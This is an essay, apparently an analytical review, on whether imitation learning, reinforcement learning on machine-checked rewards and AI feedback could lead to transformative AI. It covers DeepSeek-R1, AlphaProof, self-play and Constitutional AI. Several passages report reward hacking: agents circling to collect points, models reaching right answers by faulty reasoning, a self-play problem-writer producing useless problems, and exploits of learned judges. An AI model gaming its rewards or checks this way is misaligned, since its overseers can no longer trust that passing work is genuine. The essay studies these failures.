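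Practical robot policies often break those conditions, which may be part of why they work. Some use action chunking, committing to several actions in a row before taking a new observation. Some are diffusion policies, which refine random numbers into an action. In a simulation that Simchowitz and colleagues designed to be difficult, plain behaviour cloning went badly off course, a diffusion policy did better, and committing to four or eight actions at a time helped further. Eventually, though, sending the machine no commands at all gave smaller errors than any learned policy.

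They also proved that behaviour cloning can avoid the problem if the demonstrations cover a wide enough range of situations. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection* follows up on both remedies, on the grounds that a better learning algorithm alone cannot remove exponential error.

*Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) describes the problem as milder for discrete actions such as tokens, where it grows at worst with the square of the length.

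### LeCun's argument that errors multiply

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, has made a harsher version of this argument against language models. If any given token has probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. With e = 0.001, this is about 0.37 for 1,000 tokens and about 0.004 for a scientific paper of 5,600 tokens. Halving e only doubles the answer length at which a model has the same chance of being correct, so LeCun concluded that better training could delay the failure but never prevent it. He repeated in September 2025 that such models "are doomed", according to PPC Land's *lecun calls auto regressive llms doomed at nyu seminar*.

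The arithmetic is correct. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, argues that the dispute is about two assumptions: that errors are independent of one another and that a model cannot recover from them. Sawtell-Rickson (2025), in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*, reports that LeCun himself called independence a strong assumption in a 2024 interview.

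In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested independence with a task so simple that only keeping it up could be difficult. They gave each model a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. At every turn the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. Nearly all the models got the first turn right almost every time, yet even the best of these, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs when it answered without writing out any reasoning.

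Errors depended on one another in a way that makes LeCun's conclusion worse. The more wrong totals the researchers inserted into the record of earlier turns, the more mistakes the models made at turn 100. Larger models had the same weakness. Text predictors learn to continue a document the way it began, so a record full of mistakes probably makes another mistake more likely.

However, earlier mistakes had no effect on models that reason in writing before they answer. These models could also carry out far more steps in a single turn, with GPT-5 completing over 2,100 and Claude 4 Sonnet 432. DeepSeek-V3 failed at four steps without written reasoning, while R1, the reasoning model built on it, managed more than 100. Sinha and colleagues also rearranged LeCun's formula to show how sharply the number of steps a model can complete rises with its accuracy per step. At 99.9 per cent accuracy, a model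 has an even chance of completing about 690 steps, and at 99.99 per cent about 6,900.

This is a stronger defense of today's models than of imitation. R1 learned to reason mainly through machine-checked rewards, so the solution to compounding error came largely from a method other than imitation. One contributor to the discussion under *Contra LeCun on "Autoregressive LLMs are doomed"* had already argued that only systems trained by pure imitation have the problem. The contributor thought that fixing it by imitation alone would require a collection of model mistakes and human corrections many times larger than the internet. Others replied that a model can already revise a wrong answer partway through its reasoning. The probability of error then falls as the text gets longer, contrary to LeCun's formula.

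Systems can also correct a model's errors from outside the model. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025), a system called MAKER solved a 20-disk version of the Towers of Hanoi puzzle, which takes over a million moves, without a mistake. Several model calls voted on each move. With 99.9 per cent accuracy per step and no correction, the chance of this would be less than 1 in 10^400. But the puzzle is easier to split into small steps than a research project is, and each move has one right answer. Even so, a few moves needed many more votes than the rest because the calls tended to make the same mistake.

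A different reply is that most tokens hardly matter. In *Beyond Exponential Decay*, Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025) collect evidence that only 5 to 10 per cent of tokens depend on distant parts of the text, and propose that nearly all serious errors occur at these. This doesn't help much by itself, because even if serious errors occur only at 90 tokens in every thousand, the probability of a correct answer still falls exponentially with length. It falls more slowly than that only if the number of important tokens grows more slowly than the text. Arbuzov and colleagues suggest that it does, because even a book depends on a limited number of key decisions, but they have not measured it.

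### Whether a copy can exceed its models

A common objection to imitation is that, even at its best, it would produce a system no better than the people it copied, because training rewards the system only for matching them.

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023) argues that predicting text can be harder than writing it. The internet probably contains a list in which each entry gives the product of two primes, followed by the primes. Whoever made the list only had to choose primes and multiply them, but a model reading from left to right has to factor the product to predict them, which can be enormously harder. Results sections pose a similar problem, because the researchers only had to record their measurements, while the model has to predict them. Even ordinary prose can be harder to predict than to write, since an author may have spent hours on a sentence that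 the model has to predict at once. A model can also predict a person's mistakes without being prone to them.

Yudkowsky is right that the training signal keeps rewarding improvement beyond human level, but a model may not improve that far. He concedes that language models will not learn to factor large numbers this way, and a critic in the comments notes that the best possible score on a task is a poor guide to the score a particular system will reach. Even a superhuman predictor would not always give superhuman output. It would do so on the list of primes, where the most probable continuation is the correct answer, but given an essay by an average student, it would write an average essay. Cases like the primes are rarer when a model imitates recorded actions, because demonstrators can act only on what they know.

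In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) used chess to test whether a model can outperform the people it imitates. They trained small language models of 50 million parameters to predict moves, written as text, in human games from a collection of about a billion on the website Lichess. The models saw neither the board nor the rules. One model learned only from players rated up to 1000, another from those up to 1300 and a third from those up to 1500. The researchers rated each model by playing it 300 times against three levels of the chess program Stockfish, and counted a game as lost if the model failed to produce a legal move in five attempts.

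The models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of around 1500, but only at a low temperature, a setting that controls how random the choice of move is. At temperature 1 a model plays each move with the probability it assigns to it, and near 0 it almost always plays the most probable one. A model that matches its data perfectly plays like a player picked at random from those it was trained on, so it can't beat the best of them. Picking the most probable move works like a vote among the players. If weak players find the right move 40 per cent of the time and otherwise scatter among ten different blunders, a model that copies them exactly is right 40 per cent of the time, while one that picks the most probable move is right every time. Most of the improvement came in a small number of positions, presumably those where individual players tend to blunder.

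The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not exceed them. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to stronger players choosing more similar moves, since a vote cannot remove a mistake that most voters share. They add that their result shows errors cancelling out and gives no evidence that a model can find solutions beyond any human expert.

*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), by some of the same researchers, describes two other ways a model can outperform every one of its sources. It can take each answer from whoever knows the subject, provided that experts write more about what they know than about what they don't. It can also combine facts that no single person knew all of. The researchers tested these ideas with invented experts who wrote about a fictional world. When each of 100 experts knew only a fifth of the facts and had random false beliefs about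 the rest, a model trained on all their writing answered more than 80 per cent of questions correctly.

Combining facts is the most promising of these for research, where useful ideas often come from applying one field's methods to another. But the facts have to be in the data already. This is consistent with *Where do you get your capabilities from?*, which puts the ceiling for imitation a little above human level. That seems about right for imitating actions. The ceiling is less certain for text prediction, because some text records what happened in the world as well as what people thought.

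### Fast copies in large numbers

AI that imitates people might be transformative even if its abilities level off near those of the best humans. Transformative AI in Cotra's sense has to compress decades of research into months, and a large number of tireless copies might do that even if none were cleverer than a good scientist. If a developer could run 100,000 copies of a capable researcher, each ten times faster than the original, the copies would do a million researcher-years of work every year.

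Running more copies does not speed up work that has to happen in order. Fitting 30 years of work into six months means going 60 times faster, and if each discovery depends on the one before, only faster copies will help. Experiments set another limit. If a fifth of a project's time goes on experiments that nobody can hurry, even infinitely fast thinking makes the project only five times quicker. This limits mathematics and software much less than biology. Copies of one model also tend to share its blind spots, so a hundred thousand of them are worse at catching each other's mistakes than a hundred thousand different people.

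These limits would slow the copies but not stop them. If imitation could produce an AI that matched a good researcher in every respect, I would expect it to be transformative, at least in fields that need little laboratory work.

 The harder question is whether "in every respect" can include the way a researcher keeps learning.

### Copying someone who learns

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who expects transformative AI to come from more brain-like methods, argued in March 2026 that it cannot. His example is a deep Q network, a reinforcement learning system that learns to play Atari games. It starts by pressing buttons at random and, after a million rounds of practice, plays Breakout well. Suppose a transformer, the type of network behind language models, is trained to predict every move the system makes during this process. Developers then freeze the transformer's parameters and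 let it play by choosing the most likely next move each time.

Byrnes accepts that the transformer could play like the Atari system at a level of skill it had seen, but he doubts that it could reproduce the system's improvement. The Atari system improved because a learning rule changed its parameters millions of times, with each change building on the previous ones. The transformer's parameters are frozen, so it would have to get the same effect from its temporary internal activity alone. An ideal imitator with unlimited computing could search every possible program, find the Atari system's learning rule, and run it. A real transformer can only learn the closest approximation that its fixed network can compute. Byrnes argues that, in practice, the only way to find out what a large learning system will know after millions of steps is to run those steps, and that a developer who does so is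 no longer relying on imitation.

For people, this means a model might convincingly imitate a student both today and after a month of studying a new branch of mathematics, because the training data contain many people at both stages. It would not imitate the same student through twenty years of building a field that nobody has written about yet. Byrnes allows that future language models might match what a datacentre full of human geniuses could do in a minute, but he does not think they could match what those geniuses would do in a century cut off from the world.

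The usual reply is that language models already learn without changing their parameters, through in-context learning, in which a model picks up a pattern or fact from its context and uses it immediately. Some researchers have conjectured that this approximates ideal statistical reasoning, in which case a long enough context might replace years of study. Byrnes answers that such reasoning can only choose among ideas the network can represent, and that a really new field may require ideas well outside that range. He cites 2022 work by von Oswald and colleagues as showing that in-context learning can imitate a small number of parameter updates, far fewer than millions. He also doubts that a model could understand and extend an entirely unfamiliar science from a textbook in its context. This is a prediction, and a fair test would need a science that isn't closely related to anything in the training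 data.

Algorithm distillation is more direct evidence against Byrnes. In 2022 Laskin and colleagues trained a transformer on the recorded learning histories of reinforcement learning systems, and reported that it then improved at new tasks with its parameters frozen. This is close to the experiment Byrnes describes, though he is reluctant to take the result at face value. Even if the result is accepted, the tasks were small, and it shows that a frozen network can imitate some learning, but not that it can imitate as much as a person does over a career.

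Other critics would let the model keep notes or search a database. Byrnes thinks this confuses information with knowledge, since no set of notes would let a 15-year-old do the work of a 35-year-old expert. The better reply is that developers could keep updating the model's parameters. They could have it work on a problem, turn what it learned into training data, train it on that data and repeat. Sakana AI, a Japanese company, published a method in February 2026 that trains one network to generate such updates for another almost instantly. Byrnes acknowledges that his argument does not rule this out. He claims only that the learning would then come from the updates and not from imitation.

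His argument therefore counts against copies of people that no longer learn, but not against a system that starts as a copy and keeps learning. Such a system needs a way to tell its good ideas from its bad ones before it trains on them. Otherwise it would imitate its own mistakes, and errors would compound from one version of the model to the next, as they do within a single task.

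## Reinforcement learning on rewards a machine can check

In some fields, a program can already check a model's work. Tests show whether software works, and a proof checker shows whether a proof is valid. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a model on the results of these checks. *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls RLVR the dominant way to train reasoning models after pretraining.

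RLVR could improve models much further than imitation or human ratings can, because checking an answer, such as the factors of a large number, is often far easier than finding it. For this route to lead to transformative AI, training would have to keep making models better at checkable problems, well beyond what the base model could do. Those problems would also have to cover enough of science, or the skill would have to carry over to work that no program can check. Developers would also have to afford the computing and the practice problems. The evidence for continued improvement is now strong, at least in mathematics, but the other two conditions are more doubtful.

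### How the training works

The model first writes several answers to the same question, usually with its reasoning before each one. A program then compares each final answer with the known solution, or runs it against tests, and gives a reward of 1 or 0. The standard algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), converts each reward r into an advantage, which measures how much better the answer was than the rest of its group:

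advantage = (r − the group's mean reward) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Training makes the tokens in an answer more likely if the answer's advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. An advantage further from zero produces a larger change, although the algorithm limits how much any one update can change the probabilities.

Suppose a model writes 16 answers to a question and four are right. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If only one answer is right, its advantage is 3.87, because a rare success is more informative. But if all 16 are wrong, every reward equals the mean, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing from the question. If the model solves a problem once in a thousand attempts, all 16 answers will be wrong in more than 98 per cent of groups.

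### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

The best-known test of RLVR without human demonstrations is DeepSeek's R1-Zero, which Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) describe in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*. They started from the base model DeepSeek-V3 Base and skipped the usual stage of training the model to imitate good answers, because they suspected that human ways of reasoning would limit what it tried. A short template told the model to write its reasoning first and its answer second, each inside its own tags. The model answered questions in mathematics, coding and logic, and earned one reward for a correct answer and another for using the tags. In each of the 10,400 training steps, it answered 32 questions 16 times each.

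During training, the share of problems that the model solved in one attempt on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for strong school students, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent, far above the average contestant's score. It reached 86.7 per cent when the researchers took the most common of several answers to each problem. The low starting score probably exaggerates the gain, since base models often fail to give a usable answer. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that DeepSeek-V3, which the company made from the same base model for general use, scored 39.2 per cent, about half the trained model's single-attempt score.

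R1-Zero's answers also grew longer during training, up to thousands of tokens, as the model began to check its work and try other approaches without having been shown how. But its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. To fix this, DeepSeek built R1 with several more training stages, including training on a few thousand examples of readable reasoning and, near the end, on rewards from models trained on preferences. R1 scored only slightly higher on the AIME, at 79.8 per cent, but was much better at writing and following instructions.

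### AlphaProof

A program that checks only the final answer can reward a faulty argument. Lean, a programming language for mathematics, avoids this by checking every step. A person or program proves a theorem in Lean by applying commands called tactics, each of which changes what remains to be proved, until nothing remains.

*Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that is modelled on the company's board-game programs and treats theorem proving as a game. Each tactic, or proof step, is a move that subtracts one point from the score, so shorter proofs score higher. A network of 3 billion parameters suggests moves and estimates how long the rest of the proof will be, and a search program uses both to decide which lines to explore. The network first learned to predict 300 billion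 tokens of code and mathematics and to imitate about 300,000 steps from human proofs in Lean.

Few problems were written in Lean, so the researchers had a language model translate about a million problems from ordinary language, often in many versions, producing about 80 million. Faulty translations did little harm because a mistranslated problem still has an answer, and AlphaProof tried both to prove and to disprove the statements. The main training run took about 80,000 TPU-days, equivalent to running 4,000 of Google's TPU AI chips for 20 days.

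For the hardest problems, AlphaProof keeps training after it receives the question. It generates many variants of the problem, some simpler and some more general, and trains on them. It used this method at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, where it solved three of the six problems, including one that only five human contestants solved. A separate program solved the geometry problem, which brought the total to 28 points out of 42, one point short of a gold medal. AlphaProof needed two to three days for each problem, and experts had first translated the problems into Lean by hand. It solved neither of the two problems in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arrangement.

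### Problems the model sets itself

Both systems depended on problems that people had written. *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) removed this dependence by having one model set and solve the problems. Every problem involves a short program, an input and the resulting output. The model has to predict the output, find an input that produces a given output, or write a program that fits several examples. Running the code supplies the correct answer.

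The model also earns a reward for setting useful problems. If it solves its own problem in a fraction s of its attempts, the reward for setting it is 1 − s, except that a problem it always or never solves earns nothing. A problem solved in two of eight attempts earns 0.75, and one solved in seven of eight earns 0.125. This pushes the model towards problems it can only just solve, which get harder as it improves.

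According to *SPADE* (2026), a later paper on self-play, the process started from a single program that returns its input. After training, a 7-billion-parameter coding model averaged 50.4 per cent on standard coding and mathematics tests, up from 40.2. This was 1.8 points higher than the best comparable model trained on problems written by people. The gain grew with model size, from 5.7 points at 3 billion parameters to 13.2 at 14 billion. The "zero" in the name applies only to this last stage of training, since the base model had already learned from a huge amount of human text and code.

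The gains from such a loop level off in practice, though nothing in principle stops it from improving a model indefinitely. In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) found out why by running one for much longer than earlier researchers, on 3,323 problems in Lean. The part of the system that wrote practice problems learned to earn its reward with needlessly complicated ones, which were hard enough to qualify but taught nothing useful. Eventually, more than 80 per cent of them required a proof that one of several seemingly unrelated statements was true. The decline stopped when the researchers added a third role, a copy of the original model that scored each practice problem for clarity and relevance. With this addition, the estimated limit on the share of problems solved was 7 per cent higher than with ordinary reinforcement learning.

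After 200 rounds, the 7-billion-parameter model had solved more of the problems than a 671-billion-parameter model could in four attempts. The small model had made about 1,600 attempts at each problem and trained on its successes along the way, which makes the result less surprising. Still, it shows that a small model can keep finding new proofs for a long time if it gets suitable practice.

### Does RLVR create ability or bring it out?

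Lambert left open whether RLVR only brings out what the base model already contains, and that question applies to these systems too because they all began with a pretrained model. If RLVR does only that, this route is really an extension of text prediction.

Researchers usually test this with a measure called pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts is right. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, then

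pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

If a base model has a 2 per cent chance of solving each problem in a test on each attempt, it will score on average 2 per cent with one attempt per problem and 99.4 per cent with 256. A trained model that always solves 70 per cent of the problems and never solves the rest will score 70 per cent in both cases. The trained model is far more useful, but the base model overtakes it at about 60 attempts and can eventually solve problems that the trained one cannot.

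Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in real models. They compared base models of 7 billion to 32 billion parameters with versions trained by RLVR, on mathematics, coding and visual problems. The trained versions did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them when given tens or hundreds. On one mathematics benchmark, the largest base model solved about 9 per cent more of the problems than its trained version with 128 attempts. In a separate training run, the model's single-attempt score on the problems it was trained on rose from 26.1 to 42.5 per cent, while its score with 256 attempts fell.

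Lucky guesses explain little of this. A program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by chance, and when the researchers read the base models' reasoning on the hardest mathematics problems, they found at least one valid argument for most of the problems. The base models also assigned high probability to the trained models' solutions. By contrast, training on the written reasoning of a stronger model did widen the range of problems a model could solve. Yue and colleagues concluded that RLVR as then practised stays within the limits of the base model, but left open whether much longer training would change this.

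Others soon reported exceptions. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) cites two from 2025: ProRL, which trained for longer, and a study by Yuan and colleagues in which models had to combine skills. Both reported behaviour that the base model did not produce even when sampled many times. In *KARL* (2026), an agent trained to search for information did better with the best of two attempts than the base model did with the best of 16. But 16 attempts may be too few to settle the matter, since the base models that Yue and colleagues tested often needed many more to catch up.

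Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, explain how using old skills more reliably can amount to gaining a new one. If a problem takes five steps and a model gets each one right 30 per cent of the time, it solves the whole problem about 0.24 per cent of the time (0.3⁵). If training raises the success rate per step to 70 per cent, the model solves the problem about 17 per cent of the time (0.7⁵). They tested this by training models only on single operations in unfamiliar algebraic systems and then giving them problems with two to five operations. Success on the longer problems closely followed the product of the success rates on the steps. Some individual skills got worse, because training maximises the average reward even if that means doing worse on a few problems.

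Wang and colleagues overstate the case when they treat the five-step problem as impossible for the untrained model. At 0.24 per cent per attempt, the model has a 27 per cent chance of solving it at least once in 128 attempts and a 92 per cent chance in 1,024. Their argument is much stronger for longer problems. With 20 steps, the untrained model would need about 29 billion attempts on average and the trained one about 1,250. Someone could still argue that the untrained model already contained the solution, but finding it by sampling would be impossible in practice.

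The other limit is that training needs a success to reinforce. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) concludes from experiments in a small artificial world that whether RLVR goes beyond the base model depends on how many groups of attempts can be expected to contain a success with the new behaviour. When that number is borderline, the outcome depends on chance, so a single training run can mislead researchers in either direction. Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, reached a similar conclusion with three small language models. Some had mastered every individual step but still failed to improve on combined tasks because they never produced a complete solution during training. A modest number of worked examples was enough for them to start improving. This suggests that combining steps can be a separate skill from performing each one.

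Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, applied this to models of 7 billion to 8 billion parameters. They found which problems each model could not solve in 256 attempts, or could solve only after many, and had a stronger model write solutions to 20 of them. They trained the model on these solutions, applied RLVR, and repeated the process twice. The average score with 256 attempts rose by 9.8 percentage points over the base models, whereas ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5. Some of the ideas came from the stronger model, so the method combines imitation with reinforcement. It would be harder to use on a frontier model that has no stronger model to learn from.

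*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) adds evidence from inside the networks. It reports that training made small, gradual changes, mostly to features near the output that concern formatting. Adjusting these features directly in the base model recovered about 80 per cent of the gain. This suggests that the training runs mostly brought out abilities the base model already had. However, it leaves a fifth of the gain unexplained and may not apply to much longer runs.

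The two sides are closer than they appear. A short run on a fixed set of problems mostly makes a model more reliable at what it could already do. A longer process can add new abilities if something, such as easier variants of a problem, a search program or a teacher, keeps producing successes just beyond the model's current reach. Each success makes slightly harder ones possible. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) makes much the same point, crediting new abilities to reinforcement learning combined with search, interaction or new information. On this view, the abilities a base model starts with don't determine what it can eventually learn.

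### Mathematics and theoretical computer science in 2026

In 2026, AI systems were settling some of the most famous questions in mathematics. A year earlier, Hubert and colleagues had warned that research mathematics would be much harder than competition problems, which use a fixed stock of known concepts.

In October 2026 OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, one of the main assumptions of theoretical computer science. It concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a certain kind of logical formula can be made true by setting each of its variables to true or false. With n variables there are 2ⁿ combinations, and the hypothesis was that any method would need time that grows exponentially with n. Many proofs that other problems are hard relied on it. According to Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026), Lean had checked the proof of the refutation,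 and researchers posted simpler versions within days. Anthropic published its own refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (October 2026), for which an internal version of its Claude model found the central algorithm without human input.

Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, then proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude in November, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (November 2026). The hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, was probably the best-known open problem in mathematics. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean. Alpöge guided the approach, but said that Claude had far outpaced him towards the end, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). OpenAI's AI had also proved that quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes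 the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. A committee of experts accepted that proof in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, November 2026).

No model could have copied these proofs, because nobody had written them before. They are therefore strong evidence that models are not limited to the level of the best human mathematicians, at least for precisely stated problems. They are weaker evidence about which training signal produced this ability. The leading developers use machine-checked rewards heavily, but their published documents do not give these rewards' share of training, and at least one of the results came from an internal model. Proofs written in Lean are easy to trust, but a model could have learned to write them from Lean's feedback, from text, or from both. The computing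 used while working on the problems may also have mattered as much as training, as it did for AlphaProof.

### Work that no program can check

Cotra's scenario requires AI that can do research in general, but no program can check much of that work, such as whether a question is worth asking or whether an explanation is the right one. *SARL* (2026) describes dependence on objective answers as a bottleneck for current training. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones, though they expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly. Transformer credits RLVR with much of the recent progress in reasoning, coding and computer use, but reports that models still struggle when there is no clear right move.

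R1's development gives some direct evidence on whether improving at mathematics makes a model better at other tasks, because Guo and colleagues tested it after each stage. The first round of reinforcement learning after the readable examples raised its AIME score from 59 to 74 per cent. On two tests of how well people would like its answers to general requests, one score rose from 50.1 to 55.8 and the other fell from 77.0 to 73.2. Both improved sharply only in the last stage, to 87.6 and 92.3, when training included rewards based on preferences. So improving at mathematics did not automatically make the model better at everything. But scores on these two tests also depend on style and helpfulness, not just thought, and the tests are a poor substitute for a test of scientific judgment.

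Skill sometimes carries over between subjects. Zhao and colleagues trained their models only on code problems, yet the models' average mathematics scores rose by 10.9 and 15.2 points. Other models trained on coding problems written by people gained an average of only 0.65 points in mathematics, so transfer seems to depend on the kind of practice. Mathematics, like code, has definite answers, so transfer from code to mathematics is a much smaller step than transfer from code to, say, choosing a research programme.

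Another reply is that training can work without a checker. In *G-Zero* (2026), one part of the system looks for questions that expose a second part's weaknesses and supplies hints, and the second part learns to answer well without the hints. The paper presents its results as proof that a model can improve at open-ended tasks using only its own feedback. Such feedback can make a model apply what it knows more consistently, but it provides no independent way to discover that the model's beliefs are wrong.

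Enough of research may be checkable for reinforcement learning on these rewards to lead to transformative AI. Software runs or crashes, a chip design has a measurable speed, and a model's prediction of an experiment can be compared with the result. If AI automated mathematics, programming and much of engineering, it could greatly affect the rest of science even if people still chose the questions. However, somebody has to carry out the experiments, and training is very slow when rewards take months to arrive.

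### Little information for a lot of computing

A verdict of right or wrong contains at most one bit of information, however long the attempt was. If an attempt succeeds with probability p, the average information is

−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits,

which is 1 when success and failure are equally likely but only 0.08 when the model succeeds one time in a hundred. A text predictor, by contrast, gets a correction at every token. R1-Zero's attempts could be as long as 65,536 tokens by the end of training. Over the whole run it made about 5.3 million attempts, so all the verdicts on its answers together contained at most 5.3 million bits, which is less than a megabyte. Pretraining uses trillions of tokens.

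On the other hand, that fraction of a megabyte was enough to raise R1-Zero's score on the AIME from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent. A few bits can improve performance a lot when they select among things a model can already do. This reply is strongest if RLVR mainly brings out existing ability, because teaching a model a new body of knowledge one verdict at a time would take far more training.

Richer feedback helps a model learn. AlphaProof receives the new state of the proof from Lean after every tactic, so it gets many observations even from a failed attempt. The model also trains on the full text of its successful attempts. These can contain long arguments that it had to compute and that appear in no dataset, just as AlphaZero learned from games that no person had played.

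Still, the returns to computing can diminish steeply. Hubert and colleagues tested AlphaProof on past Olympiad problems and on the Putnam competition for undergraduates, varying the amount of computing it could use per problem. In the last two rows below, AlphaProof also trained on variants of each problem.

| Computing per problem | Olympiad problems solved | Putnam problems solved |
|---|---|---|
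| 2 TPU-minutes | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| 12 TPU-hours | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| 50 TPU-days | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| 500 TPU-days | 58.3% | 56.1% |

From top to bottom, computing increases 360,000-fold and the share of Olympiad problems solved rises by 25 points. Some slowing is natural, because the problems that remain are the hardest. Training can also replace much of this computing. By the end of its main run, AlphaProof solved about 30 per cent of the Olympiad problems with only 300 steps of search, a share that earlier versions could not match with vastly more steps. For a problem as valuable as the Riemann hypothesis, a developer may also be happy to pay for a very long search.

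### Building places to practise

RLVR needs tasks of the right difficulty, an environment in which to carry them out, and a checker for each task. These are easy to get in mathematics but not in most jobs. For example, to train a model to run a company's accounts, a developer has to build a realistic imitation of the company's software, fill it with data, and define what counts as success.

Slow checks also slow down training. Guo and colleagues did little large-scale reinforcement learning on software engineering because each evaluation took so long, and they report that R1 was not much better at it than DeepSeek-V3. Checks that require growing cells take much longer than running a test suite.

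Models can write some of the training tasks. A translation model produced AlphaProof's 80 million problems, and in *Explorer-Zero* (2026) an agent wrote its own practice tasks for AppWorld, a simulated collection of everyday apps. It scored 59.67, against 62.65 for an agent trained on the full set of human-written tasks. The apps already existed, so this saved the work of writing tasks but not of building the environment. Self-made practice also tends to go wrong unless developers watch it closely. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey, reports that collapse is the normal outcome when a system fails to filter its training data or its rewards stop reflecting reality.

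### Gaming the checker

A reward that a machine can check may still be the wrong reward. In an early OpenAI experiment that Transformer describes, agents in a boat-racing game earned points for hitting targets along the course. They drove in circles to collect points and never finished the race. The game counted the points correctly, but the designers had rewarded something other than what they wanted. A stronger learner would have found the loophole faster.

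The same problem occurs in reasoning, where a model can reach the right number by a bad argument, and training that checks only the number will reinforce the argument too. Yue and colleagues read a trained model's answers to very hard AIME problems and found valid reasoning for only four of the six problems it had answered correctly. In software, a program can pass the available tests but fail on cases they leave out, and training on those tests does not penalize the model for those failures.

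Better checkers reduce the problem. Lean rejects invalid steps, but it includes a placeholder, "sorry", for unwritten parts of a proof, so Hubert and colleagues had to make their system reject any tactic that relied on it. Lean also cannot check whether a formal statement means what its author intended. Bailey and colleagues discarded about a third of 5,000 automatically translated problems because a model classified them as impossible to prove due to translation errors. This is manageable for a famous conjecture such as the Riemann hypothesis, because experts can check a short formal statement by eye and leave the 17 million lines of proof to Lean.

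A research plan or an essay has no such statement, so developers have to use a learned judge, which is easier to fool. Guo and colleagues avoided learned reward models for R1's reasoning problems because they had seen models exploit such rewards during large-scale training. They had no alternative for general requests, but they limited preference-based rewards to the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's final stage because they had found that longer training on them could lead to reward hacking.

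## AI judges in place of human judges

When nobody can write a checker for a task, developers can ask a language model to rate the answers. Ratings or critiques that a model produces in place of human ones are called AI feedback, and they cost much less than human ratings. But AI feedback counts as a separate route to transformative AI only if it keeps improving models after people can no longer tell which of two answers is better.

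### How a model supplies the ratings

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, replaced human ratings of harmfulness with 16 written principles. They began with a model trained only to be helpful and gave it prompts designed to provoke harmful answers. After each answer, they asked the model to criticise it according to a randomly chosen principle, then to rewrite it. In one example, a user wanted to hack into a neighbour's wifi. The model first recommended an app, then criticised that answer as an invasion of privacy and rewrote it to advise against hacking. They ran four rounds of critique and revision per prompt, then trained a fresh pretrained model on the revisions and on ordinary helpful answers.

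In the second stage, the new model wrote two answers to each prompt, and another model judged which was less harmful according to one of the principles. Bai and colleagues combined 182,831 of these comparisons with 135,296 human comparisons of helpfulness, trained a reward model on both, and continued as in RLHF. Crowd workers rated the resulting model less harmful, at a given level of helpfulness, than models trained on human ratings of harm. The comparison was somewhat uneven, because the crowd workers had instructions to prefer answers that explained the model's objection, while the older human ratings had probably rewarded evasive answers. With too much training, most of the model's answers to harmful prompts began to include statements that people were valued and cared for.

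Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) is the general name for this second stage. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, compared it directly with human feedback. Their judge, a large version of Google's PaLM 2, read two candidate answers, explained which was better, and gave a probability for each. It then repeated the comparison with the answers in the opposite order, because models tend to favour one position, and the researchers averaged the two results. A reward model learned from these labels and supplied the reward for reinforcement learning. Human evaluators then assessed the trained models:

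| Measure | AI feedback | Human feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries preferred to the starting model's | 71% | 73% |
| Helpful replies preferred to the starting model's | 63% | 64% |
| Replies rated harmless (starting model: 64%) | 88% | 76% |

The small differences in the first two rows were not statistically significant. Lee and colleagues estimated that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human labels. Even when the judge was the same size as the model it trained, evaluators preferred the new summaries 68 per cent of the time.

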